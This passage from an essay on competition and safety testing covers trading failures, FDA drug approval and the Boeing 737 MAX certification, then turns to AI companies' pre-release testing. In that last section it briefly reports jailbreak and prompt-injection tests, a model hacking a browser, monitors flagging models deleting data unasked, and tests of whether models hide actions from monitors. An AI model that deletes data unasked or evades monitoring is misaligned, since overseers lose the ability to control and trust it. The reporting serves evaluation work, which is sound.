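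Knight paid for most of the damage itself and nearly went bankrupt, so it also does not look like a firm that took risks because others would bear the losses. A firm that had weighed the risk properly would have taken the cheap precautions. Competition may have helped create a business where people changed live systems quickly and saw checks as delays, but the SEC's findings point mainly to carelessness.

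### A crash that no firm's tests would have found

The failure at Knight began inside one company, which could have found it by testing, unlike the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. At 2:32 that afternoon, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

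Staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reported that autumn that high-frequency firms had bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

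By then the trouble had spread to individual stocks. Many automated traders had stopped trading because prices looked wrong, so some orders could be filled only at the token quotes that market makers leave far from the real price. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades.

The selling program followed its users' instructions, and most of the other programs apparently followed theirs. A firm can replay old market data to see how its program would have traded, but the old data do not change in response to the program. The futures exchange thought the official account overstated the role of the one large seller, and prosecutors later said that fake orders from a British trader, Navinder Sarao, had contributed to the crash. Each of these explanations involves several parties' programs reacting to each other.

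Regulators responded with automatic pauses for individual stocks, and later with price bands outside which a stock cannot trade. These measures limit how far prices can move before people have time to look at what is happening, without requiring anyone to predict how trading programs will interact.

### Auctions instead of a queue

Budish, Cramton and Shim wanted exchanges to stop processing orders one at a time. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second or a second, and then matches them all at a single price. Suppose these orders arrive during one interval:

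- Buyers want 300 shares at up to $100.04, another 300 at up to $100.02 and 400 at up to $100.00.
- Sellers offer 200 shares at $100.00 or more, 300 at $100.02 or more and 400 at $100.05 or more.

The exchange looks for the price at which most shares would trade.

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100.05 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| $100.04 | 300 | 500 | 300 |
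| $100.03 | 300 | 500 | 300 |
| $100.02 | 600 | 500 | 500 |
| $100.01 | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| $100.00 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |

All 500 shares trade at $100.02. The buyers willing to pay $100.04 get everything they asked for and pay two cents less than their limit. The buyers at $100.02 share the remaining 200. It makes no difference who sent an order first.

Sniping becomes much harder. If news arrives partway through the interval, the market maker usually has time to cancel its old offer. Suppose the snipers are 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) faster than the market maker and auctions run every 100 milliseconds. The snipers can trade against the old offer only if the news comes in the last 100 microseconds, a thousandth of the interval. Even then, they have to bid against each other. If nine snipers each want the 1,000 shares now worth $100.06, the auction price should rise close to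 $100.06, so the market maker loses very little.

Auctions would also give firms less reason to leave out checks, because they would reduce the reward for being first. The three economists told the CFTC that programs would have a fixed time to work out their next move, so firms would gain nothing by choosing fast code over reliable code. This is a good argument about checks that take microseconds, but auctions would not have saved Knight. At ten auctions a second, its router could still have sent orders to 27,000 auctions in 45 minutes.

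Exchanges have shown little interest in frequent batch auctions. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reports that no major exchange had adopted them, though some had tried related ideas. In 2021 the SEC let the exchange operator Cboe hold periodic auctions on BYX, one of its smaller exchanges, but Cboe planned to keep the continuous order book running alongside them.

*Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), by the trading firm Citadel Securities, sets out the industry's main objections to batch auctions. Traders in an auction cannot see firm prices to trade against, and they don't know whether they have traded until the result comes out. Market makers find it harder to correct prices that have moved out of line with each other. The exchange also has to divide shares among orders at the same price. If it divides them in proportion to order size, as in the example above, traders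 have a reason to ask for more than they want.

Academic work has been more favorable to the idea. *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) summarizes a study in which Jusselin and colleagues used data from the European exchange Euronext to work out the best length for an auction, and concluded that auctions often do better than continuous trading.

### Taiwan goes the other way

On March 23, 2020, during the market panic over COVID-19, the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched to continuous trading from matching orders in auctions about five seconds apart. It had been the only major market to use such auctions throughout the day, according to BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*. Two studies of the change came to opposite conclusions about whether investors gained.

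| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison market | South Korea | Hong Kong |
| Stocks and period | 100 largest, November 2019 to July 2020 | All listed stocks, a year before and a year after |
| Cost of trading | Higher overall | Lower, saving investors NT$550 million to NT$1.36 billion a year |
| Trading volume | Higher | Higher, by 15 percent after adjustment |
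| Quality of prices | Mixed | Better, with volatility down 18 percent |

Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, measured how far prices moved against market makers in the 15 seconds after a trade, which is roughly what sniping costs them. This loss rose substantially, while other trading costs fell by less. The increase was concentrated in heavily traded stocks, where races should be most common. In thinly traded stocks, the two effects canceled out.

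Citadel Securities found almost the reverse, with the 30 most heavily traded stocks gaining the most. Its strongest result was that depth, the number of shares on offer near the current price, rose from about 600,000 to 1.3 million for the average stock, while there was no similar change in Hong Kong.

The estimate of lower costs is weaker. An auction has no quoted spread, so Citadel Securities estimated trading costs from price movements over two minutes, which also depend on news. Its adjustments are also generous. Volume rose by 95 percent in Taiwan and 80 percent in Hong Kong, so Taiwan's volume ended about 8 percent higher than it would have if it had grown at Hong Kong's rate, not 15 percent higher. The firm also has a stake in the result because it makes money from continuous markets. Indriawan and colleagues had to estimate auction spreads too, but they used the prices of orders left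 over from each auction, which give a closer measure of the spread.

Their result on costs is therefore more convincing, though a larger supply of shares would still help an investor with a big order. Neither study tests exactly what Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed, since five seconds is at least five times as long as the intervals they had in mind.

Indriawan and colleagues also suggest that exchanges are reluctant to switch to auctions because sniping produces trades, and exchanges earn more when more shares change hands. An exchange that switched would give up income to solve a problem that mainly costs other people money.

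### A coil of fiber

IEX, an exchange founded to protect investors from faster traders, kept the continuous order book but added a 350-microsecond delay. It creates the delay by sending incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled optical fiber before they reach the computer that matches them.

The delay applies to everyone, but it can still protect investors because IEX itself can act in the meantime. Suppose an investor leaves an order to sell at the midpoint of the best bid and offer across all exchanges, currently $100.01. Prices elsewhere jump, and the midpoint becomes $100.06. A sniper sends an order to buy at $100.01. While that order is in the coil, IEX receives the new prices without the extra delay and raises the investor's price to $100.06. The delay doesn't protect a market maker's ordinary quote in this way, because the market maker's message to cancel also has to go through the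 coil.

Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and Citadel Securities opposed IEX's application to become a full exchange. American rules generally stop exchanges from trading at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere, so the opponents argued that a delayed quote on IEX would slow trading everywhere and might be gone when an order arrived. The SEC approved the application in June 2016, treating delays of less than a millisecond as too short to matter. In 2020 it also approved an IEX order type that extends automatic repricing to displayed quotes. Citadel Securities sued to overturn that decision and lost in 2022.

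Edwin Hu, an economist at the SEC, studied IEX's change of status and found no sign of the damage to the wider market that opponents had predicted. But the effects of a delay depend a good deal on who has to wait. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha had a delay that some market makers could avoid, and Haoming Chen and colleagues found that those market makers gained, while trading became more expensive on other exchanges.

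IEX handles only a few percent of American share trading. The New York Stock Exchange copied IEX's delay on a small sister exchange in 2017 and dropped it two years later. A firm that trades on every exchange still needs fast connections to the others, so one slow exchange does little to change how the firm builds or tests its systems.

### Making everyone check

Before the SEC's market access rule took effect in July 2011, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange without adequate limits. The rule requires any broker with access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that exceed preset financial limits or are obviously mistaken or duplicated. The broker must also document and review these controls, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Brokers can no longer legally attract customers by leaving out the checks, but they can still compete to make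 them faster.

The rule already applied to Knight. Before it took effect, Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they were good enough. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" for complying, without noticing that this was not what the rule required.

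Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC had brought under the rule (SEC 2013). The fine added little to Knight's losses, since it was less than 3 percent of what the accident had cost, but other brokers probably learned from the case that a list of controls would not satisfy the regulator.

Hard limits can also stop only part of a mistaken order. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the rest reach a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader canceled the order. Several European markets fell briefly. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million, partly because the trader could dismiss hundreds of warnings without reading them.

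In 2014 the SEC adopted a second rule, Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, for exchanges, clearinghouses and the largest alternative trading venues. It requires them to test their important systems, report serious failures to the SEC and rehearse disaster recovery with their members. Failures in 2012 had shown the need for such a rule. The exchange operator BATS withdrew its own stock-market listing after a software fault, and a failure at Nasdaq disrupted Facebook's listing. But the 2014 rule would not have covered Knight's router. The SEC proposed extending the rule to the largest brokers in 2023, then dropped the proposal in June 2025.

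The European Union goes further and has, since January 2018, required firms to test a trading algorithm away from the live market before using it. Exchanges must provide a place to test. However, the firm judges the results itself, and no authority has to approve them.

The number of accidents any of these rules has prevented is hard to estimate, because each rule applied to a whole market at once and left no similar firms without it for comparison. Their advantage over auctions and speed bumps is that regulators could impose them without asking exchanges to give up trading they rely on for revenue.

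### The speed race in 2025 and 2026

The continuous order book was still the world's prevailing way of trading in 2025, according to *Optimal Rebate Design*, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* treats the speed race as a lasting feature of such markets. In *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, an October 2026 article on a financial jobs site, McMurray describes firms that once competed mainly on low latency and now compete for computing power. They use it to train machine-learning models, including their own language models, to look for signals in material such as satellite images. A strategy that a model has learned from data is harder to check by reading the code than one a programmer wrote, so this competition may make testing harder even if it does not shorten the time spent on it.

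In October 2026, some industry executives urged exchanges to look beyond headline latency when choosing technology, according to *Exchanges warned against relying on headline latency figures* (Jakubowski, 2026). Growing volumes and the move toward round-the-clock trading have made resilience more important. A market that never closes also leaves no quiet night or weekend to install and test new software.

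There is still a market for speed, though. In China, rents for server rooms near the exchanges have been rising, according to the newspaper *Securities Times*. In July 2026, the company that runs Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, was preparing to sell faster access to posts from the network's ten most influential accounts, according to Techdirt's *high frequency trading* page. The company was aiming the service at organizations that lose the most from "a delay in information".

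## Do compulsory approvals hold up under competition?

European trading firms judge their own test results, but medicines and airliners need compulsory approval. Nobody may sell or use them until an authority has accepted the evidence that they are safe.

In the earlier example, a compulsory approval stops firms A and B from deploying early. Both test and end up better off, and neither has to trust the other. Outsiders no longer bear the risk of untested systems.

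The firms still compete, because whoever wins approval first can sell without rivals for a while. They may start testing sooner, which does no harm. They may also press the authority for a quick answer, or design the product so that it needs less examination.

### Frances Kelsey and the sixty-day clock

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that had been sold in Europe since about 1957. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had started work there a month earlier. She recalled in a memoir for the FDA that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy case for the newest reviewer.

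The 1938 law required evidence that a drug was safe, but a company could start selling it after 60 days if the FDA had not objected. About a dozen medical officers, some working half-time, reviewed all the applications. On the 59th day, someone checked that any necessary letter had gone out. Kelsey understood that the agency had once missed the deadline.

She and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, all found gaps in Merrell's application. The clinical evidence was about thirty doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than to studies. The FDA told Merrell the application was incomplete, and Merrell had to resubmit it.

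Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for a long time. Merrell's representative already knew of the problem but had not mentioned it. Kelsey reasoned that a drug that harmed adults within a few months might also harm a fetus exposed for up to nine. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It declined to study it further and offered a warning label instead.

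Merrell had hoped to sell thalidomide by Christmas 1960, apparently the peak season for sedatives, and was about to miss a second Christmas. In September 1961 it brought its own investigators to a meeting to argue its case. The criticism of the FDA stopped when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data. On 30 November Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide, which doctors had linked to severe birth defects. The drug affected about 10,000 infants worldwide, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'*.

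The approval requirement held, but the law let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigation" with almost no supervision. Merrell and its partners had distributed over 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 American doctors, according to Seidman's 1977 study of drug regulation, *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. About 20,000 patients took them, and doctors reported that 624 were pregnant. Kelsey learned that some doctors had heard that the drug was about to go on sale and that they didn't need to keep careful records. Ten American babies had deformities linked to these tablets, and at least seven more had deformities linked to thalidomide from abroad.

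Congress closed much of that loophole in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies now needed the FDA's permission to test a drug on people and had to prove with controlled studies that it worked. As Clarke explains in *50 Years*, the FDA got 180 days to review an application, and a drug could no longer go on sale without its explicit approval. If an overworked reviewer missed the deadline, the company now had to wait, whereas before 1962 the drug would have gone on sale by default.

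Critics doubt that the new rules would have stopped thalidomide. The Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who argue that laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the defects, and that a trial of ordinary size might have missed them in newborns. They may be right, but Kelsey held the drug back because the evidence was thin, not because a test had revealed the defects. During the 14 months of delay, doctors in Germany and Australia discovered the harm it caused. American families were therefore protected partly because European families had already been harmed. If every country had waited, better trials would have had to provide that warning.

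### What waiting costs

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had left consumers worse off. He estimated that the amendments had cut the number of new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) from 41 a year to 16.

Peltzman also tested whether requiring proof of efficacy had saved people from wasting money. If doctors had been prescribing useless drugs because of exaggerated claims, demand should have fallen as they learned the truth. He compared demand for drugs soon after their launch with demand four years later and found little difference, even before 1962. He put the savings from fewer ineffective drugs at about $100 million a year. He estimated annual losses of $300–400 million from fewer drugs and less information, and about $50 million from weaker competition, for a net loss of $250–350 million a year.

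This method relies on doctors to find out which drugs work, but they may fail to. A doctor who sees a few dozen patients with a disease can't easily tell a weak drug from a useless one, and doesn't suffer the consequences of a mistake. At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson told Peltzman about a drug that doctors often prescribed even though most experts thought they should almost never use it.

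The FDA replied that innovation had begun to decline before 1962 and that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman had already allowed for the earlier decline, and he said an unpublished version of the FDA's list showed a significant change. The agency also testified that Americans were not missing any valuable drug "known to be safe and effective". Seidman points out that this was nearly true by definition, because the FDA decided what counted as known.

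The pharmacologist William Wardell made an argument that was more awkward for the FDA. He compared the drugs introduced in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971 and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from their country's caution. The FDA had approved no new cardiovascular drugs from 1968 to 1972, and staff there told Seidman that one very suspicious official had been able to block them. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau retracted the agency's earlier testimony. But one of the heart drugs that critics said Americans were missing was practolol, which turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining. Its British maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

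Delay can also push people toward worse alternatives. Mulligan (2021) argues in *Peltzman Revisited* that patients waiting for an approved treatment turn to unproven ones outside the FDA's control, and that the faster approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 therefore brought very large net benefits. The vaccines are an unusual case because few drugs can allow an economy to reopen.

FDA officials had their own reasons to approve drugs slowly. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the 1970s, said he could not find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, whereas hearings criticizing approvals were too frequent to count. Patients injured by a drug can testify, but families usually don't know when an earlier approval would have saved someone.

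### Drugs approved just before a deadline

By the early 1990s, drug companies and patients' groups wanted faster decisions from the FDA. Under a 1992 law, companies began paying the agency fees, which it used to hire more reviewers, and it promised to decide on most applications within six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others. After 1997 the 12-month limit fell to 10 months. By 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs.

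The review deadlines let researchers study how time pressure affects an evaluation. In the best-known study, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They counted how many later had severe safety problems, meaning that the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a label.

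The first version of Carpenter's study found severe problems in 14 percent of drugs approved near a deadline and 3 percent of the rest. The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. A senior official, Douglas Throckmorton, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few corrections can change the comparison considerably.

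*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a larger follow-up, began by examining whether deadlines affected the timing of 1,034 drug approvals since 1950. For priority drugs under the six-month limit, a drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. Approvals had not clustered in the sixth month before the deadlines existed. For other drugs, approvals clustered at 12 months and then at 10 when the deadline moved, a shift that is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

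The FDA had good reason to hurry, because it had promised to meet the deadline for nine in ten applications and risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it failed. Once a review was late, finishing it quickly no longer helped the agency reach its target. Missed deadlines were also obvious immediately, unlike bad approvals, which might take years to come to light.

Carpenter and colleagues then looked at the safety of 337 drugs approved under the deadlines. After allowing for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience, they found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

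Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, continued to dispute the link. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found clear errors in the data and said Carpenter and colleagues had left out obvious alternative explanations. One such explanation might be that a difficult drug takes longer to review and is also more likely to cause trouble later. After they cleaned the data and added controls, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant.

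Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals in the United States, Europe and East Asia and found that nearly 19 percent came in December. No regulator had a formal year-end target, and the FDA's own reporting year ends in September. Drugs approved in these rushes had significantly more reported adverse effects, including deaths. They were not noticeably more novel than other drugs, and companies had not timed their applications to get a December decision. Cohen and colleagues think officials were trying to finish pending work before the year ended.

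Reports of adverse effects are a rough measure, since popular drugs generate more of them. Cohen and colleagues also can't measure the drugs' benefits, so they can't tell whether patients were worse off overall. But together with the 2012 timing results, their work makes it likely that hurried reviewers let more problems through, though the size of the effect at formal deadlines is uncertain.

The FDA was not competing with another agency. Companies could not sell a drug before approval, so those that wanted faster reviews had to seek them through Congress, and the 1992 law sped up reviews for all applicants at once.

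### A new airliner on an old certificate

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, its existing A320 with new engines that used about 15 percent less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new airplane. Then in July 2011 American Airlines, which had long bought its new jets from Boeing, ordered 260 from Airbus. It also agreed to take 100 updated 737s, a model Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing launched that airplane, the 737 MAX, the next month.

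Neither Boeing nor Airbus could sell an airliner without a certificate, so neither could gain by skipping certification. But an entirely new airliner would have taken Boeing years longer than updating the 737, and airlines would have had to retrain their pilots. The MAX was the 12th derivative of the 737, a 1960s design, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, approved the MAX on 8 March 2017 by amending an existing certificate. This let Boeing concentrate on showing that the changes were safe.

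Training also mattered to the sale. If the FAA judged the MAX similar enough to the previous 737, pilots could switch after a short computer course, with no simulator time. In December 2011 Southwest Airlines ordered 150 of the new jets, and Boeing promised the airline $1 million off each jet if the FAA required simulator training. Any new feature that pilots had to learn about could therefore cost Boeing at least $150 million on this one order.

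The MAX's larger engines sat higher and farther forward than the old ones, and in some steep maneuvers they tended to lift the nose. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS originally worked only at high speed and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. After test flights in 2016, engineers extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far and dropped one of the two signals. It now relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a fault in that sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

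In 2013, Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and more training. In March 2016, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA staff responsible for training did not know that Boeing was making the system more powerful.

### How the danger got past the FAA

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every airliner, so it authorizes manufacturers' employees to examine much of the work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees answered to company managers, and 39 percent of respondents to a 2016 internal survey said they had felt undue pressure. The fullest account of how this arrangement failed is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure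 prepared after an 18-month investigation.

Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognize a false activation of MCAS and counter it within seconds. In 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator and considered the outcome catastrophic. Some of Boeing's authorized employees knew of this result but did not tell the FAA. The Transportation Department's inspector general also found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the 2016 changes to MCAS, but key certification engineers did not.

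On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). A replacement sensor was misaligned by about 21 degrees, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including reliance on one sensor, information missing from the manuals and maintenance mistakes. The airplane had had the same fault the day before, but that crew switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely.

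The FAA estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the airplane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS played a central part but thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's actions.

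Boeing at first maintained that the MAX had met every certification standard and that pilots could have handled the fault with an existing procedure. In October 2019 its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that the company had made mistakes. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot the following year. The FAA maintained that it had followed its normal certification process. The House investigators did not dispute that the MAX complied with the rules, but they thought this made the failure worse.

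Others judged the system less harshly. Republicans on the House committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. An expert panel appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and that certifying the MAX as a new type would not have made the review more rigorous.

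Competition explains a lot about the MAX, including the decision to update an old design and the determination to avoid training. House investigators wrote that schedule pressure was "visible to all Boeing employees" on the program. Competition explains the reliance on a single sensor less well. Every MAX already carried two of these sensors, and Boeing eventually fixed the problem by making the software compare them and act only once. As at Knight Capital, the missing precaution would have cost little compared with the loss. The risk of losing money did not prevent the mistake either, even though the grounding ended up costing Boeing many billions of dollars.

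### What kept an approval firm

Both Kelsey and the FAA relied on the manufacturer's data, and both manufacturers left out something important. Kelsey found the omission because she read a medical journal that Merrell did not control and treated missing evidence as a reason to refuse approval. An authority may not need its own laboratories if it has other sources of information and can make the applicant supply missing evidence.

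Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the FDA, could resist Merrell's pressure partly because the government paid her salary. Merrell could complain to her superiors but not replace her. Boeing, by contrast, employed the people who examined its work on the FAA's behalf, and its schedule depended on that work. A US law of December 2020 therefore gave the FAA the power to approve these employees individually and forbade managers to interfere with them. The FAA still delegates, since it would need a far larger staff to do all the examinations itself.

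A deadline doesn't always weaken a review. Kelsey worked under a much shorter one than the reviewers Carpenter studied, but she could stop the clock by listing what was missing, and the FDA faced no penalty when she did. After 1992, a late decision could cost the agency part of its budget. Cohen and colleagues suggest relieving this kind of pressure by giving some drugs approved during a rush a second review before the final go-ahead.

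A rule that applies to every seller protects a careful company only if it also treats similar products alike. The Boeing 737 MAX and an all-new Boeing plane would both have needed a certificate, but the MAX had an easier path to one, which rewarded Boeing for presenting a significant change as a small one. A similar approval system for AI models would need a rule for when an updated model counts as a new one.

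Withdrawing an approval is also much harder than withholding one. Kelsey wanted every problem settled before approval because removing an approved drug was "quite a tedious procedure". After the Lion Air crash, hundreds of MAX jets were in service and airlines had built their schedules around them. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and the European Union did so on 12 March. The FAA, which had certified the airplane, followed a day later. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required every MAX pilot to train in a simulator.

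## How does the AI race weaken testing before release?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves when a new model is safe enough to release. Outside testers can usually examine it beforehand only if the company agrees. If they find a gap in the evidence, they can't delay the release the way Frances Kelsey delayed a drug's approval at the FDA. The company also writes the main public account of the tests, called a system card.

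### What OpenAI tested in Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model that the company released on September 3, 2026, and described as the most capable it had broadly deployed. Some of the tests check whether the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its refusals, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in something it reads, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of one set of prompt injections, up from 96.23 percent.

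Other tests measure dangerous abilities. Astra scored 56 percent on 322 questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. OpenAI's warning level was 31 percent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI's staff also told Astra to break into a widely used browser and gave it no expert hints. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some protections, and after another 12 hours against the official release. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities.

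Alignment tests examine what a model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. OpenAI used a simulated environment to replay 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether its monitors would detect Astra trying to hide what it was doing.

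OpenAI ran most of these tests itself. The outside testers included the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior; SecureBio, which studies biological risks; and the security company Irregular. Anthropic also ran most of the evaluations of its Claude Fable 5.1 model in-house, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), published two days before OpenAI's.

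Apollo had access to Astra for three days. For two of them, it could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. AISI reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its work on whether monitors could follow Astra's reasoning.

More computers can shorten some kinds of testing. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 processor-hours, which a thousand processors could finish in a little over eight days. Laboratory studies of whether a model helps people carry out dangerous work are much harder to speed up. OpenAI said more of these studies might change its view of Astra's biological risk, and in the meantime it kept stricter safeguards as a precaution.

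### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, but some later testers had less than a week. One called this "reckless", a remark repeated in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025).

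Accounts from eight people are fairly good evidence that testing became shorter, but GPT-4 may be an unusual baseline. OpenAI had few close rivals at the time, so it had less reason to hurry. Automation may also explain part of the change, since some tests that once took a team weeks can now run overnight.

Testers were making similar complaints in July 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some were getting days instead of the weeks they once had. Researchers also often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and the company limited how many requests they could send.

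A limit like this can matter as much as the number of days. Suppose a tester wants to run 10,000 long tasks, each needing 100 requests to the model, and the company accepts 60 requests a minute. The tasks would take more than 11 days. In three days the tester could finish 2,592 of them, or 864 if two other groups shared the connection equally. By the 3/*n* rule, 864 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 0.35 percent, more than ten times the limit for 10,000 such runs.

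Access is sometimes better. Apollo had a fast connection to Astra and completed 30,000 runs of a single test. But it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare some of Astra's results with an older model's.

Competition probably shortens testing periods, because every extra week gives rivals a week to catch up. It is less clearly a cause of the limits on testers' requests. Companies have limited computing power and would have to ration it even without rivals, though a company in less of a hurry could give testers more days to make up for those limits.

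### Testing one version and releasing another

In April 2026 AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that its outside testers had confirmed the repair. But AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only OpenAI's claim that the repair worked. Since the first search took six hours, a short delay to the launch might have been enough for a second one.

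Testing different versions can also be good practice. Anthropic gives outside testers versions with and without training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals can hide a model's abilities. Its own tests generally use the final version. Apollo tested a "near-final" version of Astra that it considered representative. The risk comes from changes made after the last outside test, and it grows when a company is still adjusting the model or its safeguards close to launch.

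### When the system card appears

A system card can influence a release only if someone outside the company reads it beforehand. In the spring of 2025, Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after people started using the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. Its later card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, which apparently uses the same model but generates several lines of reasoning and selects the best. OpenAI decided, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, that a more powerful version of a tested product did not need its own full examination.

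OpenAI published Astra's card on the day of release and revised it three times that month. On September 9 it clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". On September 22 it corrected scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 needed corrections after two days, mostly to labels and formatting. To their credit, both companies listed their changes openly. But the September 9 revision affected how much confidence readers should have in the results, and Astra had already been on sale for six days.

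By then OpenAI also had a successor, GPT-6.1, according to *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical commentary on the card. If so, anyone studying Astra that autumn was studying a model its developer had already moved beyond.

### Tests that models have outgrown

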